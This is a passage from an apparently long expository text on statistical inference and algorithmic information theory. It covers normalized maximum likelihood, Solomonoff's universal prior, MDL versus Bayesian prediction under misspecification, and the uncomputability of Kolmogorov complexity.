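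The models in an infinite list cannot all have equal weight. Grünwald considers a list that includes every possible Markov chain, each as a separate model. A model with one member has a COMP of zero, so NML alone would select a chain that gives the observed data a probability of one. To prevent this, we have to add the number of bits needed to name the model, and any code for the names favours some models over others. The usual choice is a code whose lengths grow very slowly along the list, which keeps the preference small.

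COMP can also be infinite for a single model. One example is the class of normal distributions with a known spread and an unknown mean. Some member of the class fits the measurements well wherever they are centred, so the sum over all possible data (here an integral) is infinite. Restricting the mean to a fixed interval makes COMP finite, but the analyst has to choose the interval.

Grünwald and Roos recommend a more general remedy: multiplying P̂ by a weight that depends on the parameters. They call it a luckiness function because it determines for which data the statistician will be lucky and get a short code from a small sample. The weight need not sum to one or express a belief, but they compare choosing it to choosing a prior and accept that it often contains a subjective element. *LNML-based Causal Discovery with Latent Confounders* (2026) uses such a function to favour causal diagrams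 with few arrows, and describes it as a way to include prior knowledge. NML therefore does without a prior in sense (b) only when there are finitely many models and each has a finite COMP.

### The return of the sample space

Kolmogorov wanted to measure one object without placing it among alternatives. NML does not do this, because the denominator in its formula includes every record that could have occurred. The code length of the observed record therefore also depends on records that were not observed. *Normalized Maximum Likelihood Code-Length on Riemannian Data Spaces* (2025) states that NML is a probability distribution over the sample space.

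A model's complexity also depends on the design of the experiment. In Cueva's study, a theory about the value of money becomes less complex when all the gambles have similar payoffs, because its parameters then have little effect on the predictions. Cueva regards this as an advantage, since a model that could hardly have failed in one experiment might easily have failed in another.

The dependence is harder to defend when designs differ only in their stopping rule. Suppose our 100 tosses ended with a tail, and the experimenter had planned to stop at the 30th tail instead of after 100 tosses. The record has the same probability as before under each possible bias of the coin, so a Bayesian with a uniform prior reaches the same posterior. But the possible records now have no maximum length, and the values of P̂ add up to infinity, so the NML code that took 91.9 bits no longer exists without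 a luckiness function. Jeffreys' prior also changes with the stopping rule, so Bayesians who use it have a similar problem.

Even if the number of tosses is fixed, we have to know it in advance to make predictions with NML. After three heads, NML gives a fourth head a probability of 0.905 if the experiment ends with the fourth toss, and 0.903 if it ends with the fifth.

The sum can also be too large to compute. For 100 tosses it has only 101 different terms, one for each number of heads, and Grünwald and Roos report exact formulas for several common models. But *From Entropy to Epiplexity* calls the calculation intractable for deep neural networks, and *LNML-based Causal Discovery* has to use an approximation. Predictive codes are often the practical alternative. Laplace's rule gives our record 91.3 bits. It uses only the tosses that occurred, so the stopping rule doesn't affect the result,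 but its two imaginary tosses are equivalent to a uniform prior.

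## Solomonoff induction and its universal prior

Minimum description length leaves the choice of model class to the statistician. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a predictor that covers every pattern a computer can generate, so nobody has to specify the patterns in advance. He still wanted a prior, but one that could serve as an objective starting point for induction, as Sterkenburg (2015) explains in *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability*. Solomonoff's paper contained several versions of the idea, some of them imprecise. Leonid Levin made it rigorous in 1970 and 1971.

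### Random programs instead of random data

As the example of four coin tosses showed, a reasoner who gives all sequences the same probability cannot learn from the data. Solomonoff applied the uniform distribution to programs instead of sequences. The universal prior M(x) is the probability that a universal machine's output begins with x when its input is a series of fair coin tosses.

This makes patterned sequences more probable. Suppose some 20-bit program prints 01 over and over. The tosses produce this program about once in a million attempts, so M gives the first 1,000 bits of the pattern a probability of at least 2^-20. A fair coin would produce the same 1,000 bits directly with probability 2^-1000.

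Levin's version uses monotone machines, which read their input and write their output from left to right and can never erase what they have written. They do not have to halt, so a program can print the digits of π forever. K(x), by contrast, is defined using only programs that print x and halt. A universal monotone machine can simulate any other monotone machine after reading that machine's code word, as in the proof of the invariance theorem.

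To find M(x), we add up the probabilities of all the inputs that produce x:

M(x) = Σ 2^-|p|.

Here |p| is the length of p, and the sum runs over the minimal programs for x, those whose last bit the machine must read before it can finish printing x. Solomonoff (2003) explains in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* that this condition prevents double counting. If the machine prints x after reading 10110, it also prints x when the input is 101100 or 101101, but the 1/32 that 10110 contributes already includes both.

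Predictions are conditional probabilities. After the data x, the probability that the next bit is 0 is

M(0 | x) = M(x0) / M(x),

where x0 is the string x followed by a 0.

### Two programs that fit the data

Suppose only two programs fit the data so far. One is 5 bits long and prints a 0 next, and the other is 8 bits long and prints a 1. Their weights are 2^-5 = 8/256 and 2^-8 = 1/256, so M(x) is 9/256 and M(x0) is 8/256. The probability of a 0 is therefore 8/9.

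Bayes's theorem gives the same answer. Each program is a hypothesis whose prior is its weight. The 5-bit and 8-bit programs both give the data a probability of 1, so their posteriors are 8/9 and 1/9. Programs that print different data have a likelihood of zero and drop out. If the next bit is 1, the 5-bit program also drops out, and the 8-bit program then has a posterior of 1.

On a real universal machine, infinitely many programs fit any data, and all of them contribute to M. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) traces this approach to Epicurus, who advised keeping every explanation consistent with the observations, and William of Ockham, who preferred the simplest one. M includes every program that fits but halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. A method that used only the shortest program would instead predict 0 with certainty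 in this example.

### Programs that fall silent

If a third program of 6 bits prints x and then nothing more, because it halts or because it runs forever without further output, its weight of 4/256 raises M(x) to 13/256. The probability of a 0 is then 8/13 and that of a 1 is 1/13. The remaining 4/13 is the probability that nothing follows x.

For every string x, some programs print x and then nothing more. M(x0) + M(x1) is therefore less than M(x), which makes M a semimeasure rather than a measure. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) point out in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* that we can turn any program for x into one that stops after n bits, where n is the length of x. They use this to show that the share of M(x) missing from the sum is at least a constant times 2^-K(n).

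We cannot delete the silent programs, since no algorithm can always tell whether a program will print anything more. Levin accepted them and widened the class of hypotheses to the semicomputable semimeasures, which are those an algorithm can approximate from below. M is semicomputable because we can run all programs in parallel and add a program's weight when it prints x. Levin proved that the semicomputable semimeasures are exactly the distributions that monotone machines produce from fair coin tosses. An algorithm can list all of these machines, but no algorithm can list exactly the computable measures. In *Universal Prediction*, Sterkenburg (2018) takes this to be the main reason for using semimeasures.

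Solomonoff preferred to restore the missing probability by dividing both predictions by their sum. In the example, this gives 8/9 and 1/9 again. The normalized version is a true measure but no longer semicomputable. Others interpret the missing share as the probability that the sequence, or even the universe, ends. Sterkenburg objects that if an ending were possible, we could encode it in the data like anything else. He sees semimeasures as mainly a formal necessity.

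### Dominance and the regret bound

The central property of M is dominance. For every semicomputable semimeasure μ and every string x,

M(x) ≥ c × 2^-K(μ) × μ(x),

where K(μ) is the length of the shortest self-delimiting program for μ, and c is a positive constant that depends on neither μ nor x. The reason is that the random input may happen to begin with a description of the machine that generates μ. A description of k bits comes up with probability 2^-k. From then on, the universal machine does what the described machine would do with random input, so it prints x with probability μ(x).

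The coin in the earlier example lands heads one time in ten, so it gives each record of 1,000 tosses with 100 heads a probability of about 2^-469. If the coin's description, including the constant, is 100 bits long, M gives the same record a probability of at least 2^-569, far more than the 2^-1000 that a fair coin gives it.

When loss is measured in code length, dominance bounds M's regret, which is the number of extra bits it loses relative to another predictor. M loses at most 569 bits on this record, compared with 469 for a predictor that uses the coin's true bias and 1,000 for one that always assigns probability 0.5. M's regret relative to this coin is at most 100 bits on every record, whatever its length or source. By the same argument, any Bayesian mixture that gives hypothesis i the weight w(i) has regret of at most -log₂ w(i) relative to i.

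The regret of normalized maximum likelihood grew by half a bit with each doubling of the number of tosses, whereas this bound of 100 bits does not grow. The difference arises because the regret is measured against the coin that fits best after the fact, while the bound is relative to one coin fixed in advance. A bound for M relative to the best-fitting coin must also include the length of a description of that coin's bias. For n tosses, stating the bias to within about 1/√n takes roughly ½ log₂ n bits.

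### Convergence to the true probabilities

Dominance also limits the number of bad predictions. Suppose a 100-bit program prints an infinite sequence, such as the binary digits of π. M gives every opening segment of the sequence a probability of at least 2^-100. This probability is the product of the probabilities M gave to the successive bits. Whenever M gives the correct bit a probability of 1/2 or less, the product falls by at least half, so this can happen at most 100 times in the whole sequence.

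Solomonoff proved a similar result in 1978 for data that involve chance. Suppose the data come from a computable measure μ. Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, states the bound as

E Σ (M(0 | x) - μ(0 | x))² ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ) + O(1).

The sum is over all opening segments x of the sequence, and E is the average over sequences that μ produces. The proof has three steps.

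1. By dominance, M's average regret relative to μ is at most K(μ) bits plus a constant, however many bits we predict.
2. This regret is the sum of the average extra losses on the individual bits.
3. If we measure loss with natural logarithms, which multiplies it by ln 2, the average extra loss on a bit is at least twice the squared difference between the two probabilities. The total squared difference is therefore at most half of the total regret.

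For the coin with a 100-bit description, the total squared error is at most 34.7 on average. On average, therefore, M's probability differs from the coin's by 0.1 or more on at most about 3,500 tosses. Since the total is finite, the difference shrinks to zero with probability 1.

The bound does not specify when the errors will occur. Hutter (2007) notes in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* that it gives no guarantee for the next observation. After three heads in a row, for example, it allows a prediction of 0.7, 0.8 or almost anything else.

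Hutter also shows that after n ones in a row, M gives a probability of 2^-K(n), up to a constant factor, to the next bit being 0. This is the weight of a program that prints n ones and then a zero. A 0 is therefore more probable after 2^20 (1,048,576) ones than after a typical number of ones of about that size. Hutter admits that this looks odd but doesn't find it completely absurd, since some changes do come at simple numbers. For example, people expected major software failures on 1 January 2000.

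Laplace's rule learns in the same way as M, but it makes different predictions from the same data because its prior is different. Suppose we have seen 1,000 ravens, all of them black. With a uniform prior on the proportion of black ravens, the probability that the next million are also black is only about 0.1%, and the probability that all future ravens are black is zero, because a uniform prior gives no weight to a proportion of exactly 1. M gives a fixed positive weight to the program that prints ones forever, so the probability that the pattern never breaks approaches 1 as observations accumulate. We can get much the same result without M by putting half of the prior on exactly 1 and spreading the rest uniformly. The posterior for "all ravens are black" is then 1,001/1,002.

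### The coding theorem

K(x) depends on a single program, while M adds up infinitely many. To compare the two approaches, we can feed fair coin tosses to a universal prefix machine, the kind that defines K(x). The discrete universal distribution m(x) is the probability that this machine prints exactly x and halts. It is the sum of 2^-|p| over all programs for x, so it is at least 2^-K(x). By the coding theorem, all the longer programs together increase it by at most a constant factor:

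K(x) = -log₂ m(x) + O(1).

The proof, which Lang outlines in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, turns many long programs into one short one.

1. Run all programs in parallel. When a program prints x and halts, add its weight to an estimate of m(x). The estimate rises towards the true value.
2. Each time the estimate passes a larger power of two, 2^-k, give x a new code word of k + 1 bits.
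3. The code words for x have a total weight of at most m(x), and the values of m(x) for all strings add up to at most 1. Kraft's inequality also works when the lengths arrive one at a time, so there are enough code words for every string.
4. The shortest code word for x is at most two bits longer than -log₂ m(x). A machine can decode it by repeating the first three steps, and the universal machine can imitate that machine at a fixed cost.

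If a string has 2^20 programs of 100 bits each, their combined weight is 2^-80. The string must also have a program of 80 bits, to within an additive constant.

By the theorem, 2^-K(x) is, up to a constant factor, the probability that a random program prints x. The e-value 2^d from the test of randomness therefore compares a random program with access to P against the hypothesis P as explanations of the data.

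The correspondence is looser for M. A string of n ones has a complexity of about K(n), which has no upper limit as n grows, but M gives every such string at least the weight of the program that prints ones forever. According to Hutter, K(x) and -log₂ M(x) can differ by on the order of K(n) for a string of n bits.

### The representation theorem

M is exactly a Bayesian mixture. To see this, we sort the programs by the code word with which they begin. All programs that begin with the code word for machine i contribute the weight of the code word, w(i), times the probability that machine i prints x when its input is random. If ν_i is the semimeasure that machine i produces, then

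M(x) = Σ w(i) × ν_i(x).

This is an average over all semicomputable semimeasures, and its weights are a prior over hypotheses.

Wood and colleagues also prove the converse. Any mixture of all semicomputable semimeasures whose weights are positive, semicomputable and add up to at most 1 is exactly the M of some universal machine, apart from the value for the empty string. To build the machine, we split each weight into powers of two and turn each power into a code word. For example, a hypothesis with weight 3/8 = 1/4 + 1/8 gets one code word of two bits and one of three. Mathematicians already knew that the two definitions agree up to constant factors. This theorem shows that they give exactly the same class of priors, and therefore of predictors.

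Sterkenburg's 2015 paper extends the theorem in two ways. First, the weights can always be computable and add up to exactly 1. Second, the random input can come from any computable measure that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability, not just from a fair coin, subject to a minor condition on the machine's code words. A suitable change of machine compensates for the change of input.

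The second extension weakens two common arguments for M, one from indifference and one from Occam's razor. Solomonoff justified the fair coin by the principle of indifference, since we have "no a priori reason to prefer one rather than the other" among inputs of the same length. But a coin that lands on 1 nine times in ten yields the same class of priors. With that coin, a program of eight ones has a probability of 0.43, while a shorter program of five zeros has a probability of 0.00001. Sterkenburg concludes that the links to indifference and Occam's razor may result from one way of writing the definition.

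The prior over hypotheses is not unique either, because M determines the probabilities of the data but not how we divide them among hypotheses. In an example of the kind Lang gives, one hypothesis is that every bit is 0, another that every bit is 1, and a third that a single fair toss decides between these two sequences. Giving each hypothesis a weight of 1/3 leads to exactly the same predictions as giving 1/2 to each of the first two and 0 to the third.

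Hutter nevertheless defends the weights 2^-K(ν) as the best choice. Any other semicomputable weights with a short description can give μ more weight than 2^-K(μ) by at most a constant factor, so they can improve the error bound by at most a constant. Sterkenburg replies that we can write every universal prior with weights that are this good, so the argument favours none of them. Moreover, the convergence proof requires only dominance. Wood and colleagues construct a dominant semimeasure that isn't the M of any universal machine, by making the first bit exactly fair and using a dominant semimeasure for the rest. Sterkenburg therefore doubts that Occam's razor helps explain why M predicts well.

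### Bayesian inference with a particular prior

Solomonoff induction is Bayesian inference in which the hypotheses are all semicomputable semimeasures and the prior comes from a universal machine. Hutter writes that Solomonoff "completed the Bayesian framework" by supplying the hypotheses and the prior, which Bayesians normally have to choose themselves.

The universal prior has an advantage when somebody invents a theory after seeing the evidence. Astronomers knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it with general relativity. A Bayesian who had never thought of the theory must decide what prior to give it and whether the old evidence can support it. The universal prior gives every computable theory a weight from the start. Hutter argues that it also penalizes theories that have the evidence built into them, because they need longer descriptions.

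Solomonoff induction does not do without a prior in either sense. It fails sense (a) because M is defined over all binary sequences, and sense (b) because it assigns probabilities to hypotheses. But once we choose a machine, M supplies the distribution over all possible texts that the Bayesian reply to Kolmogorov's "War and Peace" objection lacked.

It does meet sense (c). The coin tosses in the definition are only a way to assign weights, and the regret bound holds for every sequence, whether it comes from a coin, a novelist or a deterministic machine. The bound restricts only the competing predictors, which must be computable. M's total loss exceeds that of any such predictor by at most a constant, although M itself is not computable. The convergence theorem makes a stronger assumption about the data, that they come from a computable measure, though this measure may be deterministic. Sterkenburg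 points out that it is hard to judge whether nature satisfies this condition.

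## Where shortest descriptions and Bayesian updating disagree

By the coding theorem, the shortest program for a string has at least a fixed share of the combined weight of all its programs. Using only that program seems to follow from Occam's razor, but Solomonoff's M includes them all, and the two methods can give very different predictions from the same data.

### One hypothesis or all of them

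Vitányi and Li (2000), in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, give the example of a coin that lands heads with probability either 1/3 or 2/3. The evidence so far gives the first possibility a posterior of 2/3 and the second 1/3. The more probable hypothesis predicts heads with probability 1/3, while the posterior-weighted average of the two predictions is 2/3 × 1/3 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9.

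More tosses soon close this gap when there are only two hypotheses, but it can stay open for a very long time when the list is long. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, compare the two policies on any list of hypotheses with prior weights. For each possible next symbol, their MDL predictor finds the hypothesis with the largest product of weight and likelihood, which is the one with the shortest two-part code. It then scales the results so they add up to one. The Bayesian uses the same weights but averages over the whole list. If the true source is on the list, both predictors converge to the true probabilities with probability 1.

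They can converge at very different speeds. If the true source has weight w, the total expected squared error is at most ln(1/w) for the Bayesian mixture and 1/w + ln(1/w) for MDL. For a source with a 20-bit description, w is 2^-20, and the bounds are 13.9 and about 1,049,000. (These figures count the errors on both symbols. Solomonoff's bound counts one symbol and gives 6.9.)

MDL can predict far worse than a Bayesian mixture. Suppose there are 2^20 hypotheses with equal weights, and the true one prints ones forever. Each of the others prints a different number of ones, from 0 to 1,048,574, and then only zeros. For each of the first 1,048,575 symbols, exactly one surviving hypothesis predicts a 0. MDL compares only the best hypothesis for each symbol, and these have equal weights, so it gives 0 and 1 a probability of 1/2 each. Its total squared error is about 524,000. The mixture counts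 all the surviving hypotheses that predict each symbol, so it gives 0 a probability of about one in a million at the start and still only about one in 500,000 after half a million ones. Its total squared error is about 1.3.

The total error can also be large when the individual errors are small. In *On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences* (Poland and Hutter, 2004), the true source is a fair coin, and the false hypotheses are coins with biases of 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on, approaching 1/2. With 2^20 equally weighted coins, MDL's total squared error in the probability of heads is at least 12,000, but this total is spread over an extremely large number of tosses. By Poland and Hutter's bound, after a million tosses the expected squared error on the next toss is at most 0.00011, which is an error of about 0.01 in the probability of heads. They call this behaviour tolerable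 in practice, unlike that of the first example, where the predictions remain useless for a million steps.

### Predicting from the shortest program

The hypotheses in a two-part code can be probabilistic. Hutter's *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2005) studies a purer form of Occam's razor, in which a single program must print all the data. The monotone complexity Km(x) is the length of the shortest program whose output begins with x, whether or not the program halts. To predict the next bit, we compare Km(x0) with Km(x1). Each extra bit of program that a continuation requires halves its score.

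For a sequence that a 20-bit program prints, the correct next bit has the top score of 1 on all but at most 20 occasions. A predictor that gave every symbol a score of 1 would also meet this bound, so the incorrect bit's score is what matters, and the guarantee for it is weak. Hutter builds a universal machine on which one 64-bit program prints zeros forever, while almost every other 64-bit program prints some number of zeros followed by a one. On the sequence of all zeros, the incorrect bit ties with the correct one 2^64 - 2 times. M's probabilities for the incorrect bit add up to only about 44 over the same steps, because M counts how many programs support each continuation.

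This machine is reasonable by the usual standard, because it can run any program written for an ordinary machine after reading a 64-bit prefix. By the invariance theorem, its complexities therefore exceed the ordinary ones by at most 64 bits. Hutter leaves open whether some natural machine avoids the problem.

With noisy data, prediction from the shortest program can fail whichever machine we use. Program lengths are whole numbers, so the scores are powers of 1/2. Once the scores are scaled to add up to one, the only possible probabilities are 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/5, 4/5 and similar fractions. If a coin lands heads with probability 5/12, the nearest available values are 1/3 and 1/2, so the prediction is off by at least 1/12 on every toss, however long we watch the coin. M converges to 5/12, and so does the two-part code, whose hypotheses can contain any computable probability.

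Vitányi and Li argued that, for long data typical of a computable source, the most probable continuation is almost always the one that adds least to the length of the shortest program. Hutter accepts the theorem behind this claim but rejects the inference. The theorem shows that the program-length score and the true probability agree up to a constant factor, which is enough to reverse a choice between two continuations. In one of his examples, the data are fair coin tosses, and wrongly predicting 1 gives a loss of 2/3, while wrongly predicting 0 gives a loss of 1. The best policy is always to predict 1, for an average loss of 1/3. On a suitable universal machine, the shortest-program rule very probably keeps predicting 0 forever, for an average loss of 1/2.

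Prefix complexity K(x) is an even worse predictor. Hutter describes a universal machine on which any string followed by a 1 is exactly one bit simpler than the same string followed by a 0, so choosing the simpler continuation always predicts 1, whatever the data are. K(x) differs from -log₂ M(x) by only a logarithmic term, but the two can still give opposite predictions, because a prediction depends on the small difference between the large complexities of the two possible continuations. Hutter suggests that monotone complexity needs assumptions that M does not in order to succeed on sequences that occur in practice, but he does not suggest that it fails on them.

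### Deriving ideal MDL from Bayes's theorem

The two approaches are more alike in how they choose a hypothesis than in how they predict. Vitányi and Li start with Bayes's theorem and replace its probabilities with Kolmogorov complexities.

1. Taking logarithms of both sides gives -log₂ P(H | D) = -log₂ P(D | H) - log₂ P(H) + log₂ P(D). The last term is the same for every hypothesis, so the most probable hypothesis is the one that minimizes the sum of the first two terms on the right.
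2. Replace -log₂ P(H) with K(H). By the coding theorem, this is correct up to a constant if the prior is the universal distribution over finite objects.
3. Replace -log₂ P(D | H) with K(D | H). No choice of prior can justify this step, because the hypothesis itself determines how probable the data are.

The resulting rule, which they call ideal MDL, is to choose the hypothesis that minimizes K(H) + K(D | H). Unlike the two-part codes of the previous sections, it compresses the second part as far as possible.

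The third step works when the data are typical of the hypothesis, with a randomness deficiency near zero. Vitányi and Li express the full condition in what they call the fundamental inequality. If D is typical of H, and H is typical of the prior P, then up to constants

K(D | H) + K(H) - α ≤ -log₂ P(D | H) - log₂ P(H) ≤ K(D | H) + K(H).

Here α is the length of a program for the probabilities that H gives to data, plus the length of a program for the prior.

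A hypothesis is typical of a prior if no simple feature distinguishes it from most hypotheses, weighted by their prior probability. Suppose there are 2^1000 hypotheses, each named by a string of 1,000 bits, and the prior is uniform. Each hypothesis then has a code length of 1,000 bits under the prior, but the one named by 1,000 zeros has a very short description, so it is not typical and the inequality does not apply to it. Under the universal prior, every hypothesis is typical by definition, so only the condition on the data remains.

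When both conditions hold for the candidates, the hypothesis that ideal MDL selects has a posterior at least 2^-α times the highest among them. If α is 3 bits, the selected hypothesis is at least one-eighth as probable as the Bayesian's choice. But the guarantee is strong only for simple hypotheses. For complicated ones, α can be nearly as large as K(H), because describing the hypothesis may take about as many bits as describing the probabilities it assigns.

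The record of 1,000 zeros from the structure function example does not meet the condition on the data if the hypothesis is a fair coin. A Bayesian who starts with equal priors prefers the coin that always lands on zero by a factor of 2^1000, but ideal MDL ranks the two coins equally because it fully compresses the second part of the description. It also cannot distinguish a hypothesis with no information about the data from one that contains all the data, because both give a total length of about K(D), the smallest possible. Vitányi and Li therefore admit only hypotheses for which the data are typical, which excludes the fair coin and leaves the coin that always lands on zero.

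With this restriction, the two methods can choose differently. Suppose that a fair coin produced the 1,000 zeros, and that a Bayesian had given the all-zero coin a prior below 2^-1000. The Bayesian correctly keeps the fair coin, while ideal MDL selects the all-zero coin. Vitányi and Li accept this result, writing that "there are only data and no true hypothesis for ideal MDL".

Such conflicts are rare if one of the hypotheses is true, because the data will almost certainly be close to typical of that hypothesis, without a large deficiency. This argument does not apply when all the hypotheses are false.

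### When every model is wrong

Statisticians seldom believe that any of their models is exactly true, but they hope that with enough data their method will settle on the most useful one. In *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* (presented in 2004, journal version 2007), Grünwald and Langford constructed a task in which the method never settles on the most useful model, however much data it is given.

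The task is to predict a label, 0 or 1, from an endless list of binary features. Each classifier uses the value of one feature as its prediction. The good classifier is wrong 20% of the time. All the others are bad. Their features always match the label on "easy" examples and are independent fair coin tosses on "hard" ones. If 70% of the examples are hard, each bad classifier is wrong 35% of the time.

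Suppose there are 100,000 training examples, of which about 70,000 are hard. Any given bad feature matches the label on all the hard examples with probability 2^-70,000, but the list of features is endless, so one of roughly the first 2^70,000 will do so. With a prior that falls slowly along the list, naming that feature takes about 70,000 bits, and it then describes the labels perfectly. The good classifier has a short name but makes about 20,000 errors, so using it to describe the labels takes about 72,200 bits. The bad classifier therefore gives the shorter total description, even though it is wrong on 35% of new examples.

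More data do not help. With a million examples, both descriptions are ten times as long, and a different bad classifier has the shorter one. Grünwald and Langford prove that for a good classifier with an error rate of μ, the selected classifier can have any error rate from μ up to half of H(μ), where H(μ) is the entropy in bits of a coin with bias μ. The possible gap between the two error rates is largest at μ = 0.2, where the selected classifier can be wrong up to 36% of the time. For a good classifier with an error rate of 5%, the limit is 14%.

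Three ways of choosing a single classifier fail on this task: two-part MDL, picking the classifier and error rate with the highest joint posterior, and picking the classifier with the highest posterior after averaging over error rates. Averaging over all classifiers with the full posterior also fails, so the mixture loses its advantage over the single best hypothesis. One method that works is minimizing the "Occam's razor bound", an upper limit on a classifier's true error rate calculated from its training errors and its prior weight. Its error rate approaches the lowest available for every prior that gives each classifier some weight.

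The Bayesian's mistake is in the probability model. Applying Bayes's theorem requires turning each classifier into a distribution over labels, and the standard way is to assume that its errors are equally likely on all examples. That assumption is false here, because the good classifier's errors are predictable from the other features. When all the bad features agree, the example is easy and they reveal the label.

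The regret bound for Bayesian mixtures still holds, since it requires no assumption about the source of the data. The mixture's code length for the labels is therefore at most slightly longer than the good classifier's, even though the mixture makes more mistakes. A short code length accompanies few mistakes when the model is true, but not necessarily when it is false. Whenever the mixture predicts wrongly, it gave the actual label a probability of at most 1/2, which adds at least one bit to the code length. The regret bound therefore keeps its long-run frequency of mistakes from exceeding H(μ), which is 29% for μ = 0.05.

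Grünwald and Roos concede that these models are quite artificial. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found the same problem in ordinary linear regression, which predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of variables. Their models assumed that the noise has the same spread everywhere, but in the simulated data the spread varied. As the sample grew, the posterior moved to models with more and more variables. Bayesian inference failed both when they selected or averaged over models and when they used ridge regression, which uses one large model with a prior that favours small weights. Grünwald and Roos add that if the list of models is finite, MDL eventually finds the best one, but it may first select an arbitrarily bad one, even with fairly large samples.

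The repair that Grünwald and van Ommen propose is to raise the likelihood in Bayes's theorem to a power η, called the learning rate:

posterior ∝ P(D | H)^η × P(H).

With η = 1 this is the usual theorem. With η = 1/2 each observation counts half as much, which halves the code length of the data but doesn't change the number of bits needed to name the hypothesis. In the classification example, the code length for the good classifier falls from 72,200 bits to about 36,100, plus its short name. The bad classifier that looks perfect still takes 70,000 bits, nearly all of them for its name, so the good classifier now has the shorter total code length.

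Grünwald and Roos note that neither standard Bayesian inference nor standard MDL can learn η from the data. The proposed method, Safe Bayes, learns it with a separate procedure, which tends to choose a small η when the ordinary posterior fails to concentrate. Grünwald and van Ommen describe its results on their data as quite encouraging. The review *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) cites several other repairs, including replacing the likelihood with a different loss function and conditioning on a less detailed summary of the data.

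A universal prior reduces the risk that every model on the list is false, because the list includes every computable source. Poland and Hutter point out that assuming the truth is on the list then means assuming that some computable process, possibly a random one, generates the data. Few would object to this in practice, but nobody can run the resulting predictor. A statistician who uses a manageable list of models loses this protection against having only false ones.

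### Odds and decisions

Bayesian updating produces probabilities that one can act on. They are coherent, which means that a reasoner who bets according to them will never accept a set of bets that is certain to lose overall. Combined with the loss from each possible mistake, they also determine which action has the lowest expected loss. If missing a storm is ten times as bad as issuing an unnecessary warning, then issuing a warning has the lower expected loss whenever the probability of a storm exceeds 1/11.

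We cannot work out what to stake on the next toss from a single code length. If a record takes 91.9 bits under one class of models and 100 under another, we learn only that the first class describes it better. To set a stake, we need code lengths for all the possible continuations, and the scores derived from them must add up to one, as probabilities do. Scores from shortest programs often do not. In Hutter's 64-bit example, a zero and a one both have a score of 1. Someone who treated these scores as fair prices would pay one unit for a ticket worth one unit if the next bit is 0, and another unit for the same kind of ticket on 1. Only one ticket can win, so the buyer loses a unit whatever happens. Hutter proves that for every computable sequence, the scores of the possible next symbols add up to more than one at all but finitely many steps.

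Scaling the scores removes the certain loss but does not make the predictions good. M has the opposite problem. Its probabilities add up to less than one, so someone who sold both tickets at these prices would also be certain to lose. Solomonoff's normalization rescales them to restore coherence, but the result is no longer semicomputable.

The hypothesis that MDL selects may assign coherent probabilities, but they don't account for the chance that the hypothesis is wrong. Suppose a ticket costs 0.40 and pays 1 if the coin with a bias of 1/3 or 2/3 lands heads. Someone who relies on the best hypothesis values the ticket at 0.33 and declines, while a Bayesian values it at 0.44 and buys. The Bayesian is right under the stated posterior, which gives an expected gain of about 0.04 per ticket.

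Poland and Hutter show that MDL still supports good decisions in the long run. For any bounded loss function, its average excess loss per prediction goes to zero if the true source is on the list. But their bound on the total excess loss again contains 1/w, which is about a million for a 20-bit source, whereas the corresponding Bayesian bound contains only the logarithm of 1/w.

Coherence is also a weak requirement, because it rules out guaranteed losses but allows foolish opinions. A reasoner who is sure that a coin is fair can keep that belief through any run of heads and remain coherent. The Bayesian in Grünwald and Langford's task is also coherent, yet keeps making avoidable mistakes forever.

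### Laws with a prior of zero

Any continuous prior gives each single parameter value a probability of zero, which is why the uniform prior gave "all ravens are black" a probability of zero. Bayes's theorem multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so no number of black ravens can raise that probability. After n black ravens and no others, the uniform prior gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + N + 1) that the next N are all black. For a single raven this approaches certainty as n grows, but for any fixed n it approaches zero as N grows. The reasoner can therefore become almost certain that the next raven will be black while still giving the law a probability of zero.

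The same thing happens to laws that are special cases of more general ones. Suppose we fit the curve y = ax² + bx + c and put a continuous prior on the three coefficients. A straight line requires a to be exactly zero, so it has prior probability zero. However much data lies exactly on a line, the posterior can only concentrate around a = 0 and never gives the line itself a positive probability.

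Description lengths avoid this because descriptions are countable, so each can have a positive weight. Vitányi and Li describe a polynomial by listing its coefficients to a fixed precision. At ten bits per coefficient, a line takes about 20 bits and a parabola about 30, so a particular line has a weight of about 2^-20, about 1,000 times the weight of a particular parabola. If the points keep falling exactly on the line, the line's posterior grows at the expense of every curve that departs from it.

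Bayes's theorem allows such a prior. A Bayesian can reserve some weight for p = 1 or a = 0 and spread the rest continuously, as in the raven example. But someone has to list in advance every exact law that should get its own weight and decide how large that weight should be. The universal prior assigns a positive weight to every computable law at once. It gives no weight to laws that no program can express, such as the hypothesis that a coin's bias is exactly some uncomputable number. M can predict the tosses of such a coin well by using computable biases ever closer to the true one, but like the reasoner with the uniform prior, it never gives the exact law a positive probability.

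## What cannot be computed

The universal prior gives every computable law a positive weight, but no algorithm can compute the predictions that follow from it. K(x), the structure function and the fit of the best model are also uncomputable. An algorithm can approach some of these quantities from one side, so stopping it early still gives a reliable upper or lower bound, but no such bound is available for the others.

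### The first string above a bound

No algorithm can compute K(x) for every string x. If every program finished, we could find K(x) by running programs in order of length until one printed x. But some programs run forever, and no algorithm can always tell them apart from programs that will finish later. A 20-bit program that has run for a year without printing anything might still print x.

A cleverer method might avoid running the programs, but the following argument rules out every method.

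1. Suppose a program of 10,000 bits computes K(x) for every string x.
2. We use it as a subroutine in a second program, which goes through all strings from the shortest up and prints the first one with a complexity above 1,000,000 bits. Such a string exists because there are only finitely many programs of up to 1,000,000 bits.
3. The second program consists of the subroutine, the number 1,000,000 and some instructions for the search. Together they take fewer than 20,000 bits.
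4. The string therefore has a program of fewer than 20,000 bits, although we chose it because it has no program of 1,000,000 bits or fewer. This is a contradiction.

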